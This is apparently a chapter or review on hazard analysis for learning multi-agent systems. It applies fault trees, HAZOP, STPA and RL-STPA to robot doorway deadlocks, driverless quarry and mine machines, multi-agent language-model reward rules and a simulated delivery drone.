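$$\text{blocked} = B_1 \lor B_2 \lor (A_1 \land A_2 \land N_1 \land N_2),$$

where ∨ means "or", $B_i$ means that robot $i$ breaks down in the doorway, $A_i$ that it is at the door at a given moment, and $N_i$ that it does not give way. The tree shows that one breakdown is enough to block the door, while the deadlock needs four conditions at once. It also shows that removing any one of the four prevents the deadlock, so a team could stagger the departures or teach one robot to yield.

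This tree describes the deadlock well, but only because somebody thought of the third branch. The gates only combine causes that the team has already proposed. A team that took its basic events from the FMEA would stop at $B_1 \lor B_2$, and its tree would look complete.

Fault trees can also give probabilities, but the results depend on whether the causes are independent. Suppose each robot is at the door 5% of the time. If their arrivals are independent, both are there 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But if a dispatcher sends them out together, robot 2 might be at the door in 80% of the moments when robot 1 is. Both are then there 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of the time, which is 16 times as high. $N_1$ and $N_2$ are even more closely linked, because the robots have the same design, so either both give way or neither does. Engineers call a shared influence like this a common cause. Training can create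 common causes that don't appear in any wiring diagram, since robots with similar rewards tend to learn similar routes. Each retraining can also change how strongly the events depend on each other, which makes earlier probabilities unreliable.

### HAZOP at an electric quarry

HAZOP began in the chemical industry, where a team might ask what would happen if a pipe carried more flow than intended. As Ul Muram and colleagues explain, the team starts with a full description of the system and divides the system into parts or steps. It lists the parameters of each part, such as pressure, speed or the flow of data, and combines each parameter with a fixed set of guide words. It drops the combinations that make no sense. For the rest, it looks for causes and consequences, judges whether the consequences matter, and recommends a change.

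HAZOP requires an intended value for each parameter but not a list of known failure modes, because the guide words supply the deviations. This makes it the most promising of the three methods for learning agents.

Ul Muram and colleagues applied HAZOP and fault trees to a quarry with battery-powered driverless haulers. An excavator feeds rock to a first crusher, which fills the haulers directly or makes piles for a wheel loader to load. The haulers carry the rock to a second crusher. A site management system gives them missions and keeps them apart. Nobody designed these machines to work together, and earlier studies, according to Ul Muram and colleagues, had not used the two methods on behaviour that arises between different machines. They adapted the guide words to messages. "Late", for example, means that a message arrives too late to be of use, and "more" means that it goes to too many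 receivers or arrives repeatedly. These rows come from their worksheets:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The position of the loader or crusher arrives late | Downtime or loss of the GPS signal | A hauler does not keep a safe distance | Roadside short-range radio |
| More | Site management receives a message twice | A hauler keeps sending it | Unsafe distance from machines or people | Priorities for messages |
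| Less | A hauler receives only part of its mission | Intermittent connection | Unfinished mission, or entry into an area where people work | More wireless access points, and resending |
| Other than | A hauler receives the wrong mission or path | A wrong command that the site system does not detect | Injury, or entry into an area where people work | An efficient network protocol |

The last recommendation does not match its cause, because a better protocol would deliver a wrong command just as reliably as a right one. Checking each path against the areas where people are working would address the problem more directly.

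Ul Muram and colleagues then built fault trees for human injury, machine damage and mission failure. They conclude that all three result from a failure of communication or of one or more components. They regard communication as the most vulnerable point, but the published trees contain no probabilities to support a ranking. They also removed repeated events, which makes a tree easier to read, but a repeated event often indicates a common cause. In their worksheets, for instance, an unavailable network can stop a hauler from receiving the loader's position and also stop the system from locating the hauler.

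The tree for human injury contains a basic event called "Deadlock", apparently among the software faults of a single hauler. Ul Muram and colleagues do not explain whether this means two haulers blocking each other or two programs inside one hauler waiting for each other. In either case, the tree does not list causes of the deadlock, so it does not show an engineer what to change. It also has no branch for haulers that work properly and receive the right messages but still get in each other's way.

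### A second quarry and the question of completeness

Adach, Ali and colleagues tried a different method on a similar quarry in *Hazard Analysis on a System of Systems using the Hazard Ontology*. The Hazard Ontology is a fixed vocabulary of eleven concepts and fourteen relationships for describing how a hazard comes about. The analyst identifies the objects in a scenario and the roles they play, then fills in the hazard, its victim, and the weakness, condition and event that lead to the hazard.

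They worked through three scenarios:

- An operator tries and fails to update a wheel loader. The loader sends outdated data to the other machines, and a dump truck collides with it.
- A dump truck works near an operator in bad weather, does not detect the operator, and hits them.
- A dump truck loses its wifi connection, so nobody can control it remotely, and an excavator collides with it.

In the first and third scenarios, a problem with one machine leads to a collision with another, which an analysis of each machine by itself could easily miss. The failed update is the closest to a problem with learning agents, because an agent with an outdated policy could also mislead the others. The vocabulary places the hazard rather late, however, because it labels the collision as the hazard and the damage as the mishap. If a hazard is defined as a state that leads to a loss in the worst case, it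 would already exist when the truck and the loader come too close to each other. Engineers need to identify the hazard at that earlier point if they want time to intervene.

Adach and colleagues conclude that the ontology helps to identify hazards that arise from interaction, including some that analysts could otherwise omit. Their three scenarios support the claim that it helps to identify such hazards, but the study has no comparison with an analysis done without the ontology, which it would need to show that analysts could omit some of them. They say that the scenarios are not exhaustive and that they chose only three for simplicity and to save space. They also found that the method produces a vast amount of data and requires a good understanding of the domain.

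Having two teams analyse the same site separately gives an estimate of how many hazards both have missed. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the usual estimate for the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same hazards, which is likely for hazards that involve no failure.

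### How errors spread from one agent to another

Analyses of single machines are more useful when somebody connects them. Ali and Punnekkat, in *Composite Hazard Analysis of System of Systems for Mixed-traffic Automation*, did this for an underground mine where driverless machines share a tunnel with manned vehicles. They used FMEA, fault trees and event trees to analyse the driverless machines, the manned vehicles, the traffic management system and the safety controller separately. Event trees follow an initial event forward through safeguards that may work or fail. A software tool then linked the results where a fault in one system could influence another system, where two faults could have the same consequence, and where a safeguard in one system could counter a fault in another.

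The resulting graph shows how one error spreads. An incorrect command from traffic management can send a manned vehicle into the driverless zone and make the driverless machines behave incorrectly, and either effect can lead to a collision. In another path, outdated traffic management software fails, the driverless machines lose contact with traffic management, and a collision may follow.

The main safeguard is an emergency stop from the safety controller, but Ali and Punnekkat note that the controller cannot send it to machines that have lost contact with traffic management. A lost connection therefore contributes to the danger and also disables the protection against it. If the connection is down 1% of the time and the stop fails 1% of the time, a fault tree that treats these as independent puts the probability of both at once at 1 in 10,000, but the probability is at least 1 in 100 if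 the stop depends on the connection.

Such a graph can only connect faults that the separate analyses contain. The doorway robots' separate analyses contain no fault that explains the deadlock, so the tool would have nothing to link.

The paths in the mine run in one direction, from a source to a collision. Agents that learn from one another can also send an effect back to its source. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) divides Fromm's weak emergence, which has this kind of feedback, into a stable and an unstable form. In the stable form, some feedback reinforces the behaviour and some inhibits it, while in the unstable form all the feedback works in the same direction.

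Darius and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on text from the web. If people correct the model's errors before the text returns to the web, quality can hold up. If the next model trains on uncorrected output, errors accumulate. They call this collective quality deterioration, and it can occur whenever agents supply training data to each other. A second pattern is the echo chamber, where a group forms around certain information and works against other groups. They cite an experiment in which a small social network of only AI agents, with no recommendation engine, produced echo chambers in conflict with each other. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, which summarises the same study, adds strong coupling between agents, shared resources, and small groups of agents that influence many others, each of which can amplify a local error.

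In a warehouse, a similar loop could start if robots trained on each other's logs. One robot's preference for a certain door would appear in the logs, other robots would copy it, and the next set of logs would show the preference more strongly. A penalty for queueing would counteract this. Darius and colleagues take their patterns from scenarios and existing literature rather than measurements. The patterns are therefore useful as prompts for an analysis, but they don't show how often such loops occur.

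### Guide words for design choices

The quarry and mine studies look mainly at what happens when a sensor, message or machine departs from its design. At the doorway everything follows its design, so the guide words have to apply to the design choices, and a deviation is a difference between the designer's choice and what the global specification needs. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* allows for adapting HAZOP to robots and autonomous systems, but warns that they may need additional guide words, as well as simulation. It also points out that behaviour harmless to one system may provoke dangerous behaviour in another, which is why the table below separates local behaviour from global effects.

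The table is an illustration, not a published analysis of a MARL system. It covers the two doorway robots, and the message rows apply if each robot announces by radio when it is about to enter the doorway.

| Design choice | Guide word | Changed local behaviour | Global effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | No: no penalty for time spent in the doorway | The robot turns or pauses there as freely as anywhere else | The door stays occupied for longer | Measure the longest blockage in joint runs |
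| Reward | More: a step costs 10 instead of 1 | Detours become expensive, so the robot gives way less often | More deadlocks | Train with several penalties and count deadlocks |
| Reward | Other than: only the first robot to arrive earns the bonus | The robot learns to get through the door first | Both robots rush to the door | Compare each robot's reward with the result for the pair |
| Observation | No: the other robot's position is missing | A blocked robot repeats its move | Deadlock | Look for situations that give the same observation but need different moves |
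| Observation | Less: the robot detects others only on the next square | It reacts only when both robots are at the door | One robot has to back out | Vary the sensor range in simulation |
| Observation | Late: the other robot's position is two steps old | The robot treats an occupied door as free | Both enter at once | Add delays in simulation |
| Action | No: there is no "wait" move | The robot can give way only by going somewhere else | It may block a third robot | List situations where standing still is the only safe move |
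| Action | More: the robot can move two squares per step | It reaches the door sooner than its partner's training covered | Collision or blockage | Test robots with different speeds together |
| Message | No: the announcement gets lost | The partner treats silence as a free door | Both enter at once | Drop messages in simulation |
| Message | Early: the robot announces itself long before it arrives | The partner waits at an empty door | Queues build up | Measure the time between announcement and entry |
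| Message | Other than: two vendors number the doors differently | The partner gives way at the wrong door | The robots meet at the other one | Exchange test messages between the vendors' robots |
| Training partners | No: the robot trains alone | It never learns what to do at an occupied door | Deadlock | Run the trained robots together |
| Training partners | Less: all its partners give way | It learns always to go first | Two such robots block the door | Pair policies from separate training runs |
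| Update timing | Early: a new policy enters service before its partner has trained with it | The partner's policy no longer fits | Blockages begin after the update | Test the new policy with every policy in service |
| Update timing | Late: the policy dates from before a second door opened | The robot keeps using the first door | Traffic piles up there | Retest after every change to the building |
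| Update timing | More: both robots retrain at the same time | Each adapts to a policy that its partner no longer has | Both may switch together between yielding and pushing ahead | Compare with updating one robot at a time |

For some of these rows, a designer can do a rough calculation before running a simulation. With the original step penalty, a clear trip scores 39, a trip with the two-step detour scores 37, and a deadlock scores −30. If going straight ends in a deadlock with probability $p$, the average score for going straight is $39 - 69p$, so the detour is better once $p$ exceeds 2/69, or about 3%. With a penalty of 10 per step, the three scores become −60, −80 and −300, and the detour is better only once $p$ exceeds 20/240, or about 8%. A robot that would deadlock on 5% of its direct trips should therefore learn the detour with the lower penalty but not with the higher one. Raising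 the penalty to speed up deliveries could lead to more blocked doors instead.

The guide words help only if the list of parameters is right. The doorway robots observe four numbers, and applying "no" to any of them would never reveal that the other robot's position is missing. The team must therefore also take parameters from the global specification. If the specification mentions both robots, the doorway and a time limit, the team should check whether each agent observes each item and whether the reward depends on it.

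HAZOP can also miss combinations when a team considers one deviation at a time. Six choices and six guide words give 36 deviations for one type of robot. With robots from two vendors, there are 36 × 36 = 1,296 ways to pair a deviation in one with a deviation in the other. A team can't discuss all of these in a workshop, but it can apply each deviation to every robot that shares the design, which would be enough to find the deadlock, and leave the mixed pairs to simulation.

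### A reward for being selected

The row in which only the first robot earns the bonus has a close counterpart in the training of language models. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies systems where several agents each propose an answer and a router picks one. Only the chosen answer receives a reward, so the paper calls the feedback filtered. The designer has to decide how each agent should learn from that single reward.

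With shared reward, every agent receives the reward of the chosen answer. The resulting updates point in the right direction on average, but they are noisy because each agent's update also depends on the other agents' luck. With winner-take-all, only the agent that supplied the chosen answer receives the reward. This changes what the agents learn to do, even though it seems fair.

Ben-Gal and Tong show the problem with two agents and a router that picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. They define agent 1's contribution as the system's expected reward with agent 1 minus its expected reward if agent 2 always answered. The displaced reward is the reward agent 2 loses because agent 1 is there.

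| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Average system reward | Winner-take-all reward for agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Displaced reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, the winner-take-all reward equals the contribution plus the displaced reward. When both answers are correct, agent 1 adds nothing but still earns 0.8. When only agent 2 is correct, agent 1 lowers the system's reward by 0.8 and receives no penalty.

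The general result follows the same logic. Let $U_i$ be the reward that agent $i$ can expect from being selected. The system's expected reward $J$ is the sum of these amounts over all agents. Winner-take-all adjusts agent $i$'s parameters $\theta_i$ to increase $U_i$ alone:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} U_i = \nabla_{\theta_i} J - \nabla_{\theta_i} \sum_{j \neq i} U_j$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. The first term on the right improves the system, and the second pushes agent $i$ to reduce what the others earn. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the second term disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers. It generally remains when the router rates the answers.

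They tested the effect in eight small artificial systems where they could calculate the gradients exactly. Each system had three agents with three possible actions per situation. They trained each combination of system and reward rule 100 times, for 4,000 steps each time. On a scale where 0 is the starting performance and 1 is the best possible, shared reward averaged 0.989 and winner-take-all averaged 0.848. Winner-take-all finished lower in all eight systems, by 0.035 to 0.307. A second training algorithm gave nearly the same result, with 0.978 for shared reward and 0.846 for winner-take-all.

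Rewards in these systems are either 0 or 1, so the third row of the table probably explains much of the gap. An agent with no correct answer earns nothing whatever it proposes, so winner-take-all gives it no incentive to choose an answer that the router would pass over in favour of another agent's correct one. Similarly, a robot that earns nothing for clearing the doorway has no incentive to clear it.

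The gap also takes time to appear. When Ben-Gal and Tong used a step size too small for training to finish, the two rules ended with almost the same result, 0.788 and 0.785. A team that compared them early in training could wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

The harmful incentive has been proven in theory and observed in small systems, but not yet demonstrated in real language models. Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams of three small language models on school mathematics problems, with a router that learned to rate the answers. They predicted a measurable difference between the average updates under the winner-take-all and shared-reward rules, but their estimate was too uncertain to confirm it. In an early comparison of final accuracy, two winner-take-all runs averaged 60.6% and three shared-reward runs averaged 60.1%, too small a difference to tell the rules apart.

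Their largest experiment used 21 teams of nine agents and a router that picked answers at random. It compared winner-take-all and shared reward with a third rule, which subtracts from the shared reward an estimate of what the system would have earned without the agent. At the three learning rates used for the main test, agents trained with the third rule improved more than those with shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of those rates, four of ten shared-reward agents ended more than five percentage points below their starting accuracy, and none did with the third rule. Winner-take-all also did better than shared reward at all three rates, and the third rule's lead over it, in 21 of 30 comparisons, was not statistically significant. But a random router removes the bias of winner-take-all, so this experiment compares only how noisy the rules are. A team that tested its reward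 rule with a random router would therefore miss this bias, even if it could occur with the answer-rating router the team later deployed.

Reward records alone would not reveal the problem either. Ben-Gal and Tong construct two systems with identical agents that each output 0 or 1 at random. The first system always uses agent 1's output and the second always uses agent 2's. The rewards have the same distribution in both systems, even though a different agent controls each one. To tell the systems apart, an analyst needs records that pair each reward with what every agent did.

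## Working down from the losses with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

FMEA and HAZOP uncover the doorway deadlock only if somebody has already listed giving way as a function, or the other robot's position as a parameter. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst first names the losses, then the states of the whole system that could lead to them, and finally the commands and information that should keep the system out of those states. This order suits learning agents because stakeholders can call a blocked fire exit unacceptable before anyone knows what the agents will learn.

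### Accidents as failures of control

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Whereas a fault tree presents an accident as the end of a chain of events, STAMP explains it by the fact that no control kept the system within its safe limits. A control is anything that enforces a limit, including software, barriers, procedures and laws. Broken parts can cause accidents, and so can working parts that interact unsafely.

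The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses air traffic as an example. If every airline flew at the times and on the routes that suited it best, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm, even though no airline had made a mistake by its own standards. Air traffic control manages safety and throughput for the whole airspace, and some aircraft get a worse route as a result. The tile that sends the left doorway robot on a two-step detour works the same way.

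Another of their examples involves no controller. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as the cars did when they were carried on a ferry. Every device worked as designed, but the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks had removed the cars.

Leveson and Thomas list four assumptions behind analysing parts separately and combining the results. Analysts who do this assume that the parts operate independently, that they behave the same alone as they do together, that no feedback loops connect them, and that their interactions can be examined two at a time. Robots that learn side by side violate at least the first three.

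### Losses, hazards and constraints

Suppose the owners of the building will not accept injuries, damage to robots or goods, or undelivered orders. The analyst identifies the hazards that could lead to these losses and inverts each hazard to get a constraint. The analyst then adds a second constraint on what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway.

| Hazard | Possible losses | Constraint | If the hazard occurs anyway |
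|---|---|---|---|
| The robots block the doorway for more than ten seconds | Injury, undelivered orders | The robots must keep the doorway passable | Someone or something must detect the blockage and clear it |
| A robot moves within half a metre of a person | Injury | The robots must keep at least half a metre from people | Someone or something must detect this and prevent a collision |

Leveson and Thomas warn that wording a hazard as a cause narrows the search too early. For example, "the robots block the doorway" includes a robot that breaks down there, which "two robots face each other in the doorway" would leave out. They also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later.

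### The control structure

The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller sends control actions down to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its actions using a control algorithm and a process model, which is its representation of the process's state. In a learned agent, the policy serves as both, and any process model is implicit in its parameters and memory.

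The control structure of the doorway could look like this, assuming that the site has a human supervisor:

| Controller | Controlled process | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Both robots' policies | Reward, curriculum | Evaluation results |
| Site supervisor | Both robots | Stop, restart, move aside | Whatever the supervisor happens to see |
| Robot 1's policy | Traffic through the doorway | Cross the doorway | Robot 1's own position and target |
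| Robot 2's policy | Traffic through the doorway | Cross the doorway | Robot 2's own position and target |

The curriculum is the sequence of situations in which the agents train. "Training process" includes the algorithm, the simulator and the engineers who choose the reward. Leveson and Thomas recommend grouping like this at the start, and treat two or three pilots as one flight crew. "Cross the doorway" likewise groups several single moves.

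The diagram already shows two problems. The robots control the same doorway in parallel without exchanging information, and the supervisor is authorized to clear a blockage but has no reliable way of learning about one. Leveson and Thomas warn that parallel controllers can act quickly but may each assume that another will deal with a problem. The doorway robots cannot even assume this, because neither has any information about the other.

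It is easy to choose the wrong controlled process. A control structure does not normally show how close things are to each other. An analyst who drew each robot's wheels as its controlled process would get two separate diagrams, and the deadlock would not appear in either. The diagram has to show the doorway as something both robots control.

Feedback follows from responsibilities. For each responsibility, the analyst asks what the controller needs to know and how it could find out:

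| Responsibility | What the controller needs to know | Feedback required | Present in the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot gives way at the doorway | Whether the other robot is crossing or about to cross | The other robot's position, or a sensor at the door | No |
| The supervisor clears a blockage after ten seconds | How long the blockage has lasted | A sensor and a timer | No |
| The training process prepares the robots to share the doorway | Whether both arrive when they run together | Results of joint runs | Only if the team runs the robots together before release |

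The first row contains the observation that applying guide words to the robots' four existing inputs could not produce. The analyst can find it without having seen a deadlock, by asking what giving way requires, but needs to have made somebody responsible for keeping the doorway clear.

### Four kinds of unsafe control action

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. There are four kinds: the controller does not provide the action, provides it when it should not, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. The last kind applies only to actions with a duration, such as "cross the doorway", and not to a single move from one square to the next.

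Leveson and Thomas describe each unsafe control action with five elements: the controller, the kind, the action, the context and the hazard it can lead to. All the entries below lead to a blocked doorway. Inverting each entry gives a constraint on the robot.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Constraint on robot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Robot 1 does not cross while it stands in front of the free doorway and robot 2 waits for it | It must cross when the doorway is free and the other robot has given way |
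| Provided | Robot 1 crosses while robot 2 is crossing from the other side | It must not enter while another robot is crossing |
| Wrong time or order | Robot 1 sets off before robot 2 has cleared the square beyond the doorway | It must wait until that square is free |
| Wrong duration | Robot 1 stops partway through the doorway | It must not stop until it has left the doorway |

The context has to be a fact about the system, not a belief of the controller. "Robot 1 crosses because it has not detected robot 2" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes, and the analyst might then never look for other causes. An entry should also stay in the analysis when there is a safeguard elsewhere. The robot should not enter an occupied doorway even if the supervisor can pull it back.

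*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) uses a separate table for each control action to find the contexts more systematically. If three facts matter at the doorway (whether it is occupied, whether a robot is waiting opposite and whether a person is near), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. The analyst decides whether each of the four kinds would be hazardous in each context, which makes 32 short decisions for one action.

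According to Leveson and Thomas, the four kinds are provably complete, but this applies only to the ways a given control action can go wrong. The analyst can still miss a control action or a relevant fact, and a context table without a column for the other robot would look just as complete as one with it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), an earlier analysis of a learned controller, applies the four kinds to feedback as well as to commands. For robots that exchange messages, this approach would give a late position report its own entry.

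### Loss scenarios and requirements

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would not have its intended effect. Take robot 1 crossing while robot 2 is on its way through from the other side. Three causes are easy to find:

- The necessary feedback does not exist. Robot 1 does not observe robot 2.
- The feedback exists, but the control algorithm is inadequate. Robot 1 observes robot 2, but it trained with partners that always gave way and learned to go first.
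- The feedback arrives late. Robot 2's position is two steps old, and on the old information the doorway was free.

The deadlock itself also involves the other type of scenario, in which a controller issues a command that has no effect. Once the robots have met, each keeps commanding a forward move because it receives no signal that the last one failed. Leveson and Thomas describe a related flaw, in which a controller without feedback assumes that its earlier command succeeded.

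These scenarios lead to requirements. Before a robot crosses, it must have current information about whether another robot is crossing. A robot must be able to detect when its move has failed. If a blockage lasts ten seconds, an alarm must reach the supervisor. The alarm is needed even if the robots have learned to back out, because a robot with a flat battery cannot do so. These requirements do not prescribe a radio, a camera or a door sensor. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving such choices open at first, so that the team does not overlook a better solution.

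The scenario step depends most on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for it, partly because newcomers get stuck there and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports that STPA's developers now recommend working back from the hazard to its cause. One reason is that a cause and a hazard can occur at the same time, as when two robots arrive at a door together.

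### The training process as a controller

The robots learn their rules through training instead of getting them from a programmer, as a conventional controller does. Many of their unsafe actions are therefore caused by an earlier unsafe action during training, and the same four kinds of unsafe action apply to the reward and the curriculum. The entries below illustrate the doorway example and do not come from a published analysis.

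| Kind | Reward | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Nothing in the reward discourages a blocked doorway | The robots never meet at the doorway |
| Provided | Some squares pay a robot to move back and forth | The robots train on a floor plan with a wider door than the real one |
| Wrong time or order | Robot 1 trains with a new reward while robot 2 still runs a policy trained with the old one | Meetings begin before either robot can find its target, and both learn to avoid the door |
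| Wrong duration | A temporary penalty for crowding ends before the robots have learned to give way | Robot 1 trains with one partner for so long that it can share a doorway with no other |

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to several AI systems and found that this step needed little modification. The timing categories needed careful interpretation, because "too late" often depended on people and procedures rather than on a technical delay. Here too, a robot's command can be late by a fraction of a second, while a new reward can be late by a month if the robots have already gone into service. The paper also describes control actions that would be correct in themselves but become unsafe because of design-time decisions.

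Training has its own loss scenarios. Suppose each robot scores 39 in solo tests, the best possible result on the doorway layout. The team concludes that the robots are ready and ends the curriculum before they have ever met at the door. The feedback is accurate but covers only solo runs, so the team's process model is wrong. A suitable requirement would be to evaluate the robots in joint runs with the policies that will be in service.

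### Actions that are unsafe only in combination

Crossing the doorway is normally safe, and so is waiting in front of it. Whether either leads to a hazard depends on what the other robot does:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses | Crosses from the other side | Deadlock |
| Does not cross | Does not cross | Both wait at a free doorway |
| Crosses | Does not cross until robot 1 is through | Both arrive |
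| Does not cross | Stops partway through | Robot 2 blocks the doorway whatever robot 1 does |
| Sets off late | Sets off early | Robot 2 gets through first, or they meet, depending on the delay |

A simple correction can cause the mutual wait in the second row. If an engineer trains both robots never to enter the doorway when another robot is near, the deadlock moves from inside the doorway to in front of it, because a constraint written for one robot at a time does not determine which robot should go first.

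*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) contrasts this kind of shared control with the simpler arrangement in which a human supervises one automatic controller. Members of a team take on roles, hand over authority and coordinate with each other. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to such teams. The extended method, STPA-Teaming, adds nine dynamics of collaborative control to the control structure, then searches for unsafe combinations of control actions between controllers. The search covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

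All four can occur in a building with robots. A gap exists if nobody is responsible for clearing the doorway, and an overlap exists if both robots may enter it at once. A transfer can go wrong when a dispatcher hands a robot over to a remote operator. A mismatch arises when each robot's rules give it priority over the other.

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. A second analysis may find new factors whatever the method, so this result alone does not show how much the extension contributed. The study applies to MARL only by analogy, because it did not examine jointly trained agents.

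The number of combinations grows quickly. With one control action and four unsafe kinds per agent, each pair of agents has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. For $n$ agents with $a$ control actions each, the number of combinations between pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times (4a)^2.$$

Ten agents with one action each form 45 pairs, which gives 45 × 16 = 720 combinations. If each agent can also wait and back out, $a$ is 3 and there are 6,480 combinations. The analyst would then have to consider each combination in every relevant context.

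Kopeikin manages the growth with an algorithm that works at different levels of abstraction and allows part of the work to be automated. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what this and other ways of pruning could do for ten robots with one action each.

| Way to prune | Combinations left | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treat robots of the same design as interchangeable | 10 if all ten share a design | Robots of one design with different policies from separate training runs |
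| Keep only pairs that share a door | 80 if five doors serve two robots each | A queue at one door that blocks the way to another, or a radio channel that all ten use |
| Consider only "crosses" and "does not cross", then refine the hazardous cases | 180 at first | A case that looks safe until timing matters, such as robot 1 waiting while robot 2 stops in the doorway |
| Drop contexts that cannot occur | Depends on the site | Contexts that become possible after retraining or a new timetable |
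| Stop at pairs | 720, instead of 8,400 with groups of three | Three robots at a junction, each waiting for the next |

Stopping at pairs brings back an assumption that Leveson and Thomas criticise in older methods, that it is enough to consider interactions two at a time. Language models could propose scenarios for a long list. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, had one model generate candidate scenarios for each unsafe control action and another group them into types. They warn that this help can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

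Pruning is safest when the team records what it removed and why. If it removed a pair of robots because they never arrive together, it should put the pair back on the list when the timetable changes.

### RL-STPA: testing a policy that nobody can read

To use STPA, an analyst must be able to identify control actions and the contexts in which a controller chooses them. A trained neural network turns observations directly into motor commands, and no part of it is labelled as a control action such as "avoid the obstacle". RL-STPA, a method developed by Senczyszyn and colleagues, keeps STPA's losses, hazards and constraints but replaces the analysis of the control structure with experiments on the trained agent.

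The team first divides the mission into phases for evaluation, which it can do by time, by grouping states in which the network shows similar activity, or by asking people who know the task. The agent still trains on the whole mission, because training it on separate phases could lose behaviour that spans them. For each phase, the team builds an isolated test, looks for the four kinds of unsafe control action, and then disturbs the agent's sensors, motors or surroundings to find out when those actions occur.

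Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation with a small delivery drone in a forest. The drone had to fly no faster than 15 m/s and drop its parcel within half a metre of the target. It trained for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The mission had three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance, where the drone started on one side of an obstacle and had to reach a target on the other.

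In 20 runs at each wind speed, the success rate fell as follows:

| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Each row covers only 20 runs, so one more crash would lower the success rate by five percentage points. The exact values are therefore uncertain, but the decline is clear. A cluster of three trees reduced success to 90% even without wind.

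With a single tree and no wind, every run succeeded, but the flight paths show that the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. By the team's definitions, the hazard occurred in runs that counted as successes. An evaluation that recorded only whether runs succeeded would have missed it, which is a good reason to derive the measurements from the hazards.

The drone broke the separation constraint in still air and failed one run in 20 in wind of 4.5 m/s. These results weaken Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it trained in, with obstacles of unchanged size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s.

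Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance that was too weak, and those in medium wind to avoidance that was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong. They list both problems under actions that stop too soon or last too long. In Leveson and Thomas's scheme, the strength of an action belongs under "provided", with separate checks for too little, too much and the wrong direction. The distinction affects the remedy, since a drone that swerves too gently needs a different correction from one that stops swerving too early. Senczyszyn and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests show correlations between conditions and failures, and do not fully explain the network's decisions.

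The last step feeds the findings back into training. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million steps, and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. The method then calls for repeating the evaluation until the remaining risk is acceptable. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not report results after retraining, so their study shows that the method can find weaknesses in a policy but not that the feedback loop removes them.

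RL-STPA has been demonstrated only on a single agent. Extending it to several would require analysing combinations of their phases as well as doing more runs. A delivery at the doorway could have three phases: approach, crossing and arrival. Two robots can be in different phases, so they have 3 × 3 = 9 joint phases, and ten robots have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The deadlock occurs when both robots are crossing, so a test of one robot crossing alone would not reproduce it.

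In the drone study, Senczyszyn and colleagues identified the phases from successful missions. In the doorway example, no successful run contains a phase in which two robots stand face to face, so the team would have to look at failed runs as well. It would also have to treat the other agents' behaviour as a disturbance, varying the partner's policy, speed and starting time in addition to wind or sensor noise.

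### Does STPA suit groups of systems?

Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, argue that STPA is essentially suited to static, single systems. They applied it to driverless haulers at a quarry, where a fleet control system directs them and a remote operator can take over a hauler. The operator requests control, fleet control accepts or refuses, and an approval message switches the hauler to remote mode. In a first brainstorming session, 15 unsafe control actions were found for this procedure alone. For example, if fleet control sends the approval unintentionally, a hauler may keep moving with no controller connected.

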